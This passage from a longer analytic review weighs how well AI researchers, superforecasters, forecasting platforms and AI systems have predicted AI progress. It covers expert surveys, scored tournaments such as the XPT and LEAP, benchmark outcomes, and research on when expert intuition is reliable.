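Grace and colleagues don't know why people gave a later date for occupations than for tasks, but they suggest some possible reasons. Only the question about tasks included the instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People asked about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had named a job they thought would be among the last to go. Thinking about actual jobs may have brought obstacles to mind. Some people may also have taken "occupation" to mean only physical work, or answered about adoption despite the instructions. If so, the later date is partly a forecast of something else.

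When respondents named jobs likely to be among the last to be automated, the largest group of answers, 91, fell under computing and mathematics, their own line of work. AI has since improved very quickly in those subjects. The answer may still prove right, since machines can remain unable to do one part of a job long after they can do the rest, but the respondents may have found it easier to see the difficulties in work they knew well.

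Adamczewski pools the two questions with equal weight. The pooled 2023 answers give a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Almost all of the 26-year difference between 2073 and the published 2047 comes from including the question about occupations, and his other changes have little effect. Pooling doesn't explain why the two questions got contradictory answers, and readers who think the question about tasks is clearer have a fair reason to prefer 2047, as long as they know it leaves out the other question. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cite the survey and found seven that reported either date. Six gave only the date for tasks, and one gave both.

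Wording affects some answers less. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods notes that four differently worded questions about outcomes as bad as human extinction produced similar medians in 2023, three of 5% and one of 10%. The dates for human-level AI, the survey's best-known result, are unusually sensitive to wording.

### Scoring the 2016 milestones

Nobody can score the HLMI dates yet, but the predicted dates for some nearer milestones have passed. In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* (2023), Patrick Levermore of the research group Rethink Priorities graded the forecasts for 32 tasks from the 2016 round. He used only the answers from people who were given probabilities and asked for years, and took the median answer for each task.

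He was writing in February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. Because a task counts as feasible up to a year before anyone does it, he counted a task as feasible after five and a half years if an AI system had publicly done it by the time he wrote. He judged that 10 tasks met this test and 22 did not. The researchers' probabilities implied that about nine would.

Levermore then calculated a Brier score, on which lower is better, and got 0.19. He rounded each forecast down to the nearest probability that people had been asked about, rather than estimating a full curve for each task. For example, if the median answers were 10% at three years and 50% at ten, he treated the forecast for five and a half years as 10%.

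| Forecast for the 32 tasks | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Researchers' median answers | 0.19 |
| The same, with every wait 1.2 times shorter | 0.21 |
| The same, with every wait 1.2 times longer | 0.25 |
| The same answers, shuffled at random among the tasks | 0.31 |
| 50% for every task | 0.25 |
| No task reached | 0.31 |
| 31% for every task, the share that happened | 0.21 |

The last two rows are simple baselines calculated from Levermore's count of ten successes. The researchers did much better than someone who expected no progress, but only slightly better than someone who knew that ten tasks would be achieved without knowing which. The shuffled forecasts suggest that the researchers had some idea of the order in which tasks would be achieved, though Levermore tried only one shuffle. He found that AI had progressed faster than the researchers expected in writing text and code, and slower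 in games and robotics.

With only 32 tasks, the score is sensitive to how each one is graded. If Levermore had graded just one more task as achieved, and he had counted it as a 10% forecast, the researchers' score would have worsened by 0.025, about their whole lead over the constant 31%. He calls his judgements somewhat subjective and gives a 90% interval of 7 to 15 tasks achieved. He probably counted too few, since companies may have systems they haven't disclosed. His rounding also made the researchers look more cautious than they were. He concludes that the result should make a sceptic trust the survey slightly more, but warns that accuracy over five years may not carry over to decades. This seems about right, since the score is evidence of modest skill at short range.

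### Milestones that arrived early

In the summer 2022 survey, researchers gave AI a 50% chance of being able to write simple Python programs, such as one that sorts a list, by around 2027. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and people were soon using it to write such programs. A strict grader could object that the question described a system given only a definition of a sorted list and some examples, while ChatGPT had learned from a vast number of existing programs. Still, few respondents can have had that distinction in mind when they chose a date five years away.

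The next year's respondents moved the 50% date only one year earlier on average for the 32 tasks that appeared in both rounds, and for 11 of those tasks they moved it later. They moved the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 13 years earlier. Most of the short-range dates may have needed little correction. It may also be that ChatGPT changed the researchers' general sense of how far AI would go, but they never worked out what this implied for each task.

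In October 2023 the respondents expected AI to be able to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal in 22 years, or about 2045, and to solve long-standing problems such as a Millennium Prize problem in 27 years, or about 2050. (The Clay Mathematics Institute named seven of these prize problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for each. Mathematicians have since solved one.) They expected AI to be able to wire a new house ten years before it could solve such a problem. Members of a later panel that scores its forecasters gave much earlier dates, but for the easier target of either solving a Millennium Prize problem or substantially helping to solve one. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the panel's most optimistic quarter gave AI an 81% chance of doing this by 2040, and its least optimistic quarter gave it 30%.

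The disproof of Erdős's conjecture in May 2026 arguably counts as a publishable theorem, 19 years ahead of the median forecast. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI claimed in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that an internal system had solved one of the six remaining prize problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. For about 90 years, mathematicians have wanted to know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth or can speed up without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's proof describes a vortex that tightens and spins ever faster while its total energy stays finite. International Business Times reported in *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* that roughly 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem at once.

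It is too early to count this as a solved Millennium Prize problem. At the time of the September reports, no independent mathematicians had verified the proof and the Clay Institute had not accepted it. OpenAI translated the proof into Lean, a language in which a program checks every logical step. That makes an ordinary mistake in the argument much less likely, but people still have to confirm that the Lean statement matches the institute's problem. The institute's official description lists four statements and asks for a proof of any one of them. Mint reported in *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* that OpenAI claims to have proved two of them, C and D. Both allow a smooth outside force to act on the fluid, so a correct proof could satisfy the official wording without settling whether a fluid can break down when no outside force acts on it.

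Some headlines make the result sound more settled than the press coverage as a whole does. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) calls the problem solved in its title but mentions controversy underneath. Howlett's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, in Scientific American, reports rumours about where the proof came from and OpenAI's denial of all the allegations. The Clay Institute is unlikely to settle the matter soon, because its rules require publication and then two years of general acceptance by mathematicians, and OpenAI has said it won't seek the prize.

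If the proof holds, AI reached the milestone in just under three years instead of 27. One early arrival would not prove the respondents' probabilities wrong. The question also uses the plural "problems", so a strict grader might require more than one. But the survey's definition of feasibility supports the claim, because a milestone counts if one of the best-resourced laboratories could reach it if it tried. Both mathematical results came from OpenAI's models within four months, so they are closer to one surprise than to two. Together with the Python case, they still suggest that researchers have expected progress too late in subjects where a computer can check the answer. Levermore's findings on robotics are a good reason not to extend this conclusion to everything on the list.

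### Opinion or forecast

Defenders of the survey can reply that it was never meant to show forecasting skill. Grace and colleagues say that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and that nobody should take the answers as a reliable guide to the truth. On this view, the survey measures what researchers believe, which is worth knowing even when they are wrong. If most of them think a danger is real, for instance, a politician can't dismiss it as the worry of a few eccentrics.

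This is a good defence of some of the answers, including those on extinction, but it works less well for the dates. They move by 17 years when the question is turned round, and by more than 50 when "task" becomes "occupation", so they can hardly be called opinions. Adamczewski concedes that a purist might call expert opinion here undefined or unstable. The survey measures change much better, because AI Impacts has kept the wording almost identical from round to round. Researchers now expect human-level AI considerably sooner than they did in 2016, and that finding doesn't depend on which wording is best.

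People use the dates as forecasts. Portfolio's article calls the expected date of HLMI a key question because it determines how long society, regulators and developers have to solve the safety problems. The actual date does determine this, but the survey only estimates that date. Grace and colleagues begin their paper with the decisions that governments and companies face, and offer researchers' predictions as one piece of evidence for making them. When people plan around such forecasts, it is reasonable to ask how accurate earlier ones from the same source have been.

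In 2016, half the survey respondents gave the probability that each task would be feasible within ten years. Levermore left those answers out of his scoring because the ten years had not yet passed. That period ended in 2026, and because respondents gave a probability for that exact date, a grader could now score their answers without fitting a curve or rounding.

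## Forecasting tournaments and panels with scored questions

AI researchers know a lot about AI but aren't necessarily good at forecasting, as the organisers of the largest survey acknowledge. Tournaments attract people who may be good forecasters. Entrants give probabilities on questions that will have a definite answer by a set date, and they compete for money or a ranking. Some are superforecasters, people with a record of accuracy in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. On AI benchmarks, though, superforecasters have tended to do worse than AI experts, and both groups have usually expected scores to rise more slowly than they did.

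### Forecasts made before ChatGPT

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning at Berkeley, opened a contest on the forecasting site Hypermind. Entrants predicted the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each of the next four years. The best score on MATH, a set of problems from competitions for strong high-school students, was then about 7%. On MMLU, the test of knowledge in 57 subjects, it was 44%. The other two benchmarks tested computer vision.

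| Benchmark | Task | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, robust accuracy | Classifying images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results on MATH and MMLU both fell outside the crowd's 90% intervals. According to the 2023 Planned Obsolescence blog post *Language models surprised us*, the forecasters had thought it extremely unlikely that any system would score above 20% on MATH. Steinhardt had found even their forecasts bold. They expected 52% by 2025, and he wasn't sure that his own range would have extended to 50%, a score that a system reached in 2022.

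The error on MATH depended heavily on the date of the deadline. Minerva scored 50.3%, and its developers published the result one day before the deadline. If the deadline had fallen a few days earlier, the published record would still have been about 7%, and the crowd's forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The intervals were still too narrow, because few people had yet tried seriously to improve on the first scores, and forecasters had good reason to allow for a single paper raising the record by a large amount.

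The forecasters may also have had too little reason to try hard, since the prizes came to about $20 per person per question. Hypermind's form also limited how wide an interval they could enter. But Steinhardt had separately paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record and a particular interest in AI, to forecast the best MATH score in 2026. They gave only about a 25% chance that it would be higher than the score Minerva reached in 2022.

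In July 2022, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023, which he later scored in *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023). The best MATH score was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, meaning he had given a 41% chance to a lower score. GPT-4's 86.4% on MMLU was at his 66th percentile. Metaculus users did slightly better than he did. The Hypermind crowd's median for MMLU was about 72.5%, and the result again fell far outside its range.

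He had also written down his reasons, so he could check whether he had been right by luck. He had identified most of the sources of improvement on MATH, including larger models and better ways of getting a model to reason in steps, but had forgotten that later models would also train on more data. Two benchmarks in one year are too few to show that he is a good forecaster, but his example suggests that an expert who has just been badly surprised can forecast far better by listing what could improve a score, and by how much, than by guessing in conversation.

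### What Metaculus got right and wrong

Open Philanthropy commissioned a larger set of questions from Metaculus in 2019, with deadlines from six months to more than six years away. Javier Prieto's analysis for Open Philanthropy (2023) covered the 69 of the 111 questions that had a clear answer by June 2023. For each one, he found the percentile of Metaculus's combined forecast at which the true value fell. If forecasters have no bias, about a tenth of the true values should fall in the lowest tenth of the forecasts, another tenth in the next, and so on. Taken together, the true values for the 69 questions were spread evenly in this way.

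The even spread came from errors that cancelled out. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated progress in computing hardware and the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic measures such as the market value of technology companies, though this could easily be chance. A different mix of questions would have produced an overall bias.

Prieto gives reasons to doubt that AI advances quickly on tests and slowly everywhere else. Some of the hardware questions concerned the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and some of the leading ones don't contain the graphics processors that AI developers use. Counts of papers over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on the pace of research. Most of the questions also closed before or very soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so they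 can't be used to judge how well the same people forecast once those systems were familiar.

His other finding, that Metaculus "narrowly beats chance", is more disputable. He used a logarithmic score, which depends on how much probability a forecaster placed near the true value. A forecaster who spreads probability evenly over the permitted range gets zero. Metaculus averaged 0.701 on these questions, compared with 2.17 on all its numerical questions, and beat the even spread about 70% of the time.

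In a comment on *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023), the forum version of the analysis, Peter Mühlbacher of Metaculus objected that a success rate of 70% is not a sign of a weak forecast. The best possible forecast for the total of two dice gives every total its exact probability, but it beats a forecast that gives every total the same probability on only two-thirds of throws, because the other third produce rarer totals. Mühlbacher also pointed out that many of the tournament's questions closed more than a year before the answer came, which is unusual for Metaculus and makes the comparison with the site's average unfair.

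Metaculus had already been through a similar argument about yes-or-no questions. A critic calculated a Brier score of 0.237 on some of its AI questions, close to the 0.25 that comes from always answering 50%. Metaculus scored all 64 settled yes-or-no questions on AI and got 0.207 for its users' median forecast and 0.182 for a second forecast, which gives more weight to users with good records and moves the result further from 50%. On 88 numerical questions, it used a score that amounts to averaging the Brier score over every question of the form "will the value be below x?". The users' median got 0.096, and a forecast that spread probability evenly over the possible values got 0.172.

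These figures show more skill than always answering 50%, but that baseline is very easy to beat. In a later report on its contests, Metaculus notes that about 70% of the questions on its main feed resolve to "no". If that held for the 64 AI questions, someone who knew nothing about AI and answered 30% every time would have scored 0.21. The users' median would have been barely better than that, and only the weighted forecast would have been clearly better.

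### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and specialists to forecast the same questions about dangers from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Participants made and discussed their forecasts in four stages, and earned rewards for accuracy and for writing explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. They made their last changes on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

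By 2025, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group had assigned to four AI results that occurred. One was on QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension on long passages.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
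| The score AI reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score AI reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score AI reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI performed at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each result between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. All four results depend on the same language models, so they are weaker evidence that the experts are the better forecasters than four unrelated results would be. Even the experts were badly surprised by the Olympiad result, which they had given less than one chance in eleven.

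Some superforecasters may not have known about the latest results. Steinhardt found that in the first stage they gave only a 5% chance to a MATH score above 55% in 2024. He attributes this to their failure to anticipate Minerva, which reached 50% around the time they were answering. They raised their forecasts in later stages. The experts were more likely to have heard of Minerva in time.

Discussion didn't always help. Both groups' final forecasts put the cost of the most expensive training run in 2030 at about $100 million to $180 million, which Planned Obsolescence found baffling even in 2023. A reader who checked the full report replied that the experts had started with much higher figures and lowered them after the discussion. Developers have since spent more than $1 billion on a single model, so in this case discussion made the experts' forecasts less accurate.

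On climate technology, both groups made the opposite mistake and expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000.

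The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. Their forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate technology, so their better results on AI may partly reflect a general optimism about technology. Across all the settled questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would have put them near the bottom 3% of the participants.

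However, individuals did not beat two simple rules, "no change" and "the trend continues". According to the Forecasting Research Institute, these rules did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or about quantities that change slowly. The same rules could do much worse when a new kind of system suddenly raises the record, as happened on MATH.

The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than the typical individual's by roughly one standard deviation. It also did somewhat better than a forecast of no change, though the evidence is weak, and it didn't beat a forecast that the trend would continue. Taking the median helps because one person's overestimate offsets another's underestimate. It can't remove an error that nearly everyone shares, such as the belief in 2022 that an AI wouldn't win Olympiad gold within three years.

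The correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of each long-term risk, such as human extinction by 2100, was close to zero, so the institute could not use short-run accuracy to judge whose long-term forecasts to trust, as it had hoped to. More questions will be resolved in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

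### People who had watched the trend

The 421 people who took AI Digest's survey on 2025 differed from those participants. About three-quarters of them had worked in or studied AI, mostly for five years or less. They were also forecasting about a year ahead or less, and many of them answered after o3 had set new records in mathematics and software. Here are their median forecasts for the five benchmarks, with starting scores that include o3's where it set a record.

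| Benchmark | Task | Starting score | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Professional cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Extremely hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

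A score of 0 on RE-Bench means no improvement on the program the system starts with, and 1 means a result as good as a human expert's. The forecast was almost exactly right, though the final score comes from only five of the seven problems, and stronger, untested models might have done better. Some respondents predicted averages above 1.82, which is about the highest score the problems allow.

Epoch AI judged the OSWorld forecast fairly close when the best known score was 66.3%. That score was later corrected to 72.6%, which means respondents had predicted about three-quarters of the year's improvement. They had predicted little more than half of the improvement on Cybench. Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations respondents gave and found two likely reasons for the underestimates. Some respondents based their forecasts on how hard the tasks looked instead of extending the trend. Others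 expected companies to hide good scores, because a model that wins hacking contests attracts unwelcome attention.

The respondents' forecasts of OpenAI's own risk ratings were less useful. Their median forecasts gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its cybersecurity rating from low to medium and 65% that it would do the same for models acting on their own, and it did both. OpenAI also raised its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risk, which they had given only a 30% chance. The average Brier score for the three medians is 0.26, about what a person would get by saying 50% each time. For the chemical, biological and nuclear rating, many respondents reasoned that a model was unlikely to invent a new kind of threat. They paid too little attention to the other way of meeting OpenAI's criterion, giving real help to somebody with only basic training.

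The worst errors were on questions that weren't about benchmarks, where the median forecast was far too low for revenue and far too high for public concern. Epoch AI suggests that forecasters had less good data to extrapolate from on these questions. They also had to predict how customers and voters would behave.

People who expected human-level AI soon tended to predict higher benchmark scores, but those who expected it by 2030 were no more accurate than the rest, and if anything slightly less so. Epoch AI points out that two people can agree about next year's scores and still disagree by decades about when human-level AI will arrive, because they disagree about how relevant the scores are to it.

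### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in 2025. Every month it surveys AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, and it puts many of the same questions to members of the public. Because the panel runs for years, the institute will eventually be able to score individual members and see what the most accurate ones believe about the other questions.

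Several of the panel's forecasts already look too low. In November and December 2025, panellists predicted scores on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The following spring, they predicted the 80% time horizon measured by METR, a research group that tests AI systems. This horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI system completes 80% of the time.

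| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Known outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | 14% | not reported here | at least 33% |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), end of 2030 | 33% | top quarter: 60% or more | at least 33% |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Year the 80% time horizon reaches 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 | not reached by 8 May 2026 |

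The programming result came from OpenAI's GPT-5.2, soon after the survey closed. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the model scored 33% on the problems for the third quarter of 2025. That is five of only 15 problems, each worth almost seven percentage points. The median expert's forecast for 2026 amounts to about two problems, so GPT-5.2 had beaten it before the year began, and had equalled the forecast for 2030. A reader's comment adds that when the panellists answered, the four leading models had solved one problem each, and three different problems between them. The reader argues that the field as a whole had therefore gone from three solved problems to five, a smaller advance than going from one to five.

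Benjamin Todd, a panel member whose review of recent forecasts appeared in October 2026, says instead that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro had reached 53% by the end of 2025. He doesn't say which quarter's problems or which section he means. The score would correspond to eight problems out of 15, so it could come from another set of the same size, or from a later and better attempt at the same set. The benchmark's problems change each quarter, and scores on different sets aren't strictly comparable. The experts' forecast of 14% was too low on either figure.

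The time-horizon question shows how quickly such forecasts can go out of date. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, which had a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The experts' median forecast would now be right if the record rose by only about another 10% by the end of the year.

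The experts' two medians are also hard to reconcile. Going from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 in December means doubling about every seven months, but reaching 8 hours in 2030 would then mean doubling only once every two and a half to three years. Some experts might have expected such a sudden slowdown, perhaps because of a shortage of money or chips. It seems at least as likely that many panellists chose a plausible answer to each question without checking what growth rate it implied. The superforecasters' date of 2028 implies a milder slowdown, and on this question they expected faster progress than the experts, contrary to the usual pattern.

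### Todd's review of his own forecasts

Todd's forecasts for the panel, which he admits he rushed, were higher than most people's but still too low. On FrontierMath, he expected a best score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but the best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and had reached 94% by September 2026. AI Digest's respondents, answering months earlier than the panel, had predicted the end-of-2025 score almost exactly. The two groups may have started from different scores, because OpenAI and independent testers had published different results for o3. Still, most of the panel expected less from two years of progress than AI Digest's typical respondent had expected from one.

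Todd did better on time horizons. He predicted 6 hours for the end of 2026, with a range of about 5 to 9, and in October he thought this was on track. Most people had expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025. The figure was 5.7%, which was within his interval. He counts three forecasts within his intervals and two misses, both of which predicted slower progress than occurred.

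Revenue was again higher than forecasters expected. Superforecasters predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would reach a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Revenue is the one subject on which Todd may have been too optimistic. His median for the leading companies was $225 billion by the end of the year, although a lower figure could still fall within his range. He and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by this date.

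Todd gives two main reasons for his errors. First, nobody could be sure in early 2025 whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last or return to the older, slower rate, so he often put his forecast halfway between the two. The faster rate continued, but his approach was reasonable given the uncertainty. Second, he treated a rise from 2% to 4% as a small gain, when on a steady exponential trend it is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. He says he had corrected both errors by the end of 2025 and that his later forecasts were more accurate.

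Mathematics surprised him most. He had given AI a 7% chance of solving a famous open problem by December 2027, partly because he thought a system might answer hard questions with known answers long before it could have an original idea. If OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem is confirmed, the time between those two abilities was short in mathematics.

Todd's review has the usual weakness of self-grading, since he chose which forecasts to discuss and how to classify the informal ones. He also wrote before the end of 2026, so some of his verdicts could change. But he compares himself with other people on the same questions and admits to large errors, which makes his diagnosis more useful than a list of successes.

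### A question that readers took for a probability

Some LEAP questions are hard to score because people disagree about what the answers mean. One question described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI would write prize-worthy novels, outdo every human software engineer and develop new cures for cancer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* originally reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance.

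The panellists predicted what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for reality, not how likely each scenario was. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) compares this with an election, where a candidate forecast to get 55% of the vote might have an 80% or 90% chance of winning.

In the same way, one panellist might be certain that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario in 2030. Another might think there is a 23% chance that everybody will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both could answer "23%", although the first is sure that most of the panel will reject the rapid scenario. After this criticism and a fuller explanation by the blogger titotal, the institute changed its wording in December 2025. It now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will say the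 rapid scenario is the closest match.

The same critic complained that even the slow scenario describes a lot of progress. In it, AI handles about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher. Panellists had no option for a future in which AI more or less stopped improving. One of the report's authors replied that panellists had to pick the best match, so a person who expected almost no progress could still choose "slow". The author added that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened.

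The reply is correct about how to answer the question, but the three descriptions may still influence what people consider normal. How a question is presented can greatly change this kind of judgement. In an earlier survey by the institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, but one in 15 million when they answered in odds after seeing examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. The institute says it is testing how far LEAP's results depend on presentation. LEAP's questions about benchmark scores have much less of this problem, because anyone can look up the answer.

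### AI systems as forecasters

If people keep underestimating AI, AI systems could perhaps do the forecasting instead. In July 2026, Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten blog post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* claimed that AI systems had become as good as the best human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters, largely agreed in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

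ForecastBench generates some of its questions automatically from economic statistics, share prices, Wikipedia and records of armed conflicts. The rest come from forecasting sites and prediction markets, and often concern single events with no close precedent. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then reviews their reasoning and gives a final probability. By July the system was one of the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on the questions from forecasting sites.

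Cassi's system leads the superforecasters by too little to prove that it is better. If the two were equally accurate, a difference at least this favourable to one side would arise by chance about 41% of the time. More seriously, the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it estimates how they would have done on newer questions. It acknowledges that this estimate becomes less reliable with time, and it planned to question superforecasters again in autumn 2026.

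Metaculus makes a more direct comparison by giving the programs in its contests, called bots, the same questions as professional forecasters with excellent records. Its contest for the second quarter of 2025 had ten professionals and 93 questions. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of such comparisons, lists the bots' average scores against the professionals for four successive quarters, where a negative score means the bots lost. The scores were −11.3, −8.9, −17.7 and −20.0, and only the second could plausibly be due to chance. The bots therefore didn't catch up between mid-2024 and mid-2025, even though the models behind them were improving. According to the review, professionals still lead every individual bot on FutureEval, Metaculus's current ranking.

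The disagreement with ForecastBench may arise partly because the detailed Metaculus results are a year older. The opponents and questions also differ. The review casts more doubt on claims that models beat superforecasters when the models were tested on questions whose answers were already known. A model can pick up the answer from its training data or from a web page updated after the answer was known, and many of these papers report some leakage of this kind.

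The institute's July results give no separate score for questions about AI progress, so they don't show how well AI systems forecast AI. Good performance on conflict data and share prices may not carry over. The automatic questions reward looking up past figures and extending them, which language models do readily. This approach would have helped on Cybench, where people ignored the trend, but would have failed on MATH in 2022, when there was hardly any trend to extend. A model may also repeat the errors of the people it learned from, since its training data includes years of forecasts and commentary by writers who expected slower progress. The data also contains little about systems newer than the model itself. Searching for recent news would correct some of this. Entering AI systems in LEAP alongside its human members, on the same questions and before the answers are known, would show how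 much the searching helps.

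## Research on expert judgement and on forecasts of other technologies

Researchers have scored far more expert forecasts about politics, medicine and energy than about AI. In the best-known study, the psychologist Philip Tetlock questioned 284 people over about two decades. They commented or advised on politics and economics for a living, and they gave probabilities for events such as a peaceful end to apartheid or the secession of Quebec. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) puts the total at about 29,000 predictions.

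According to the review *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, the experts were less accurate than a rule that extended the recent past into the future, and much less accurate than more elaborate statistical models. Tetlock called experts who explain everything with one big idea hedgehogs, and those who combine many smaller ideas foxes. The foxes were more accurate, partly because they were more willing to change their minds. *Expert Political judgment*, another summary of the study, reports that after a surprise the foxes changed their probability estimates by about 59% of the amount probability theory required, and the hedgehogs by only 19%. If the evidence justified lowering an estimate from 80% to 50%, a typical fox would lower it to about 62% and a typical hedgehog to about 74%.

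These experts had little reason to try hard, because Tetlock had promised them anonymity and there was no public contest to win. Forecasters did much better in a tournament that the US intelligence agencies began in 2011. Tetlock's team won it, beating the simple average of a control group by 60%. Training people to avoid common biases improved accuracy by about 10%, as did letting them work in teams or trade predictions in a market. A better formula for combining their forecasts added another 35%. The top 2% of forecasters did just as well the following year, so luck can't explain their results. The older study is therefore best read as evidence about experts whose forecasts nobody scores, and most people who have made public predictions about AI are in that position.

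### When experience produces skill

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing that expert intuition fails, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and nurses whose intuition was excellent. The two psychologists expected to disagree when they compared their evidence, but they mostly agreed. Their paper *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) concludes that people develop reliable intuition only if their environment is regular, so that recognisable signs tend to come before particular outcomes, and if they have long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback.

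Nurses who care for newborn babies meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby had a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers who questioned them about past cases identified the signs they were using, some of which were not in the medical literature. Stock picking lacks regularity, because any public sign that a share will rise has already raised its price. Good feedback also depends on regularity. Larrick and Feiler point out in *Expertise in Decision Making* that experience can teach accurate lessons only if the task is predictable.

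Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, so a forecast based on explicit calculation may succeed even where their conditions are not met. They cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and psychology, that compared human judgement with formulas. The formulas were more accurate in 63 studies, the people were more accurate in 8, and there was no real difference in the other 65. Formulas have an advantage when the signs are weak, because they use each sign the same way every time.

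AI progress is only partly regular. Spending on chips and scores on established benchmarks often follow trends for several years, but a single new system can break a trend, as Minerva did on MATH and o3 did on FrontierMath. Human-level AI has no precedent. Tetlock found that experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers on long-range political questions. Kahneman and Klein took this as a sign that nobody can forecast distant political events. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (2023), the forecaster Nuño Sempere quotes Tetlock's finding that accuracy fell toward chance about five years ahead, but also cites a later study in which experts forecast slow-moving political variables 25 years ahead and got a good Brier score of 0.07. A constant forecast could do as well if the events were rare.

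AI researchers get much less feedback on their forecasts than on their experiments, which show within hours or weeks whether an idea worked. Someone who predicts the best score on a benchmark every year gets only ten results in a decade, and several of those may depend on the same model. A chess master, by comparison, needs an estimated 10,000 hours of practice. A few rounds of feedback can still help, as Steinhardt's improved forecasts after the surprise on MATH suggest. But nobody has ever had feedback on a forecast of human-level AI, so no one can have a trained intuition about the date, however confident they are. Kahneman and Klein found that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy.

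### Further obstacles

AI companies keep much of the best evidence about AI progress secret. Sarma and colleagues give the example of how much AI research is now done by AI. The most informative records, such as internal productivity figures and logs of code changes, belong to the companies, so outsiders rely largely on reports from the companies' own researchers. Secrecy also leaves forecasters starting from outdated results. Just before OpenAI announced o3, outsiders were still extrapolating from the old FrontierMath record, though OpenAI's staff must already have known that it was far too low.

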